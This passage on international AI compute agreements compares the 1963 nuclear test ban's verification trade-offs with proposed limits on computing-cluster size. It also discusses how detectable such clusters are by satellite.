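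How much of this risk to accept is a political decision. War on the Rocks cites the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which each government's demands reflected how much uncertainty it thought it could accept. The resulting treaty did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without intrusive inspections.

Proposed AI agreements would require inspectors to find clusters of very different sizes. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of clusters with the computing power of as few as 16 H100s, far too small for satellites to detect. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 5,000 or 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. Satellite images could help enforce the higher limit if nobody was hiding clusters, but a cluster just above the lower limit could fall below the 10-megawatt threshold.
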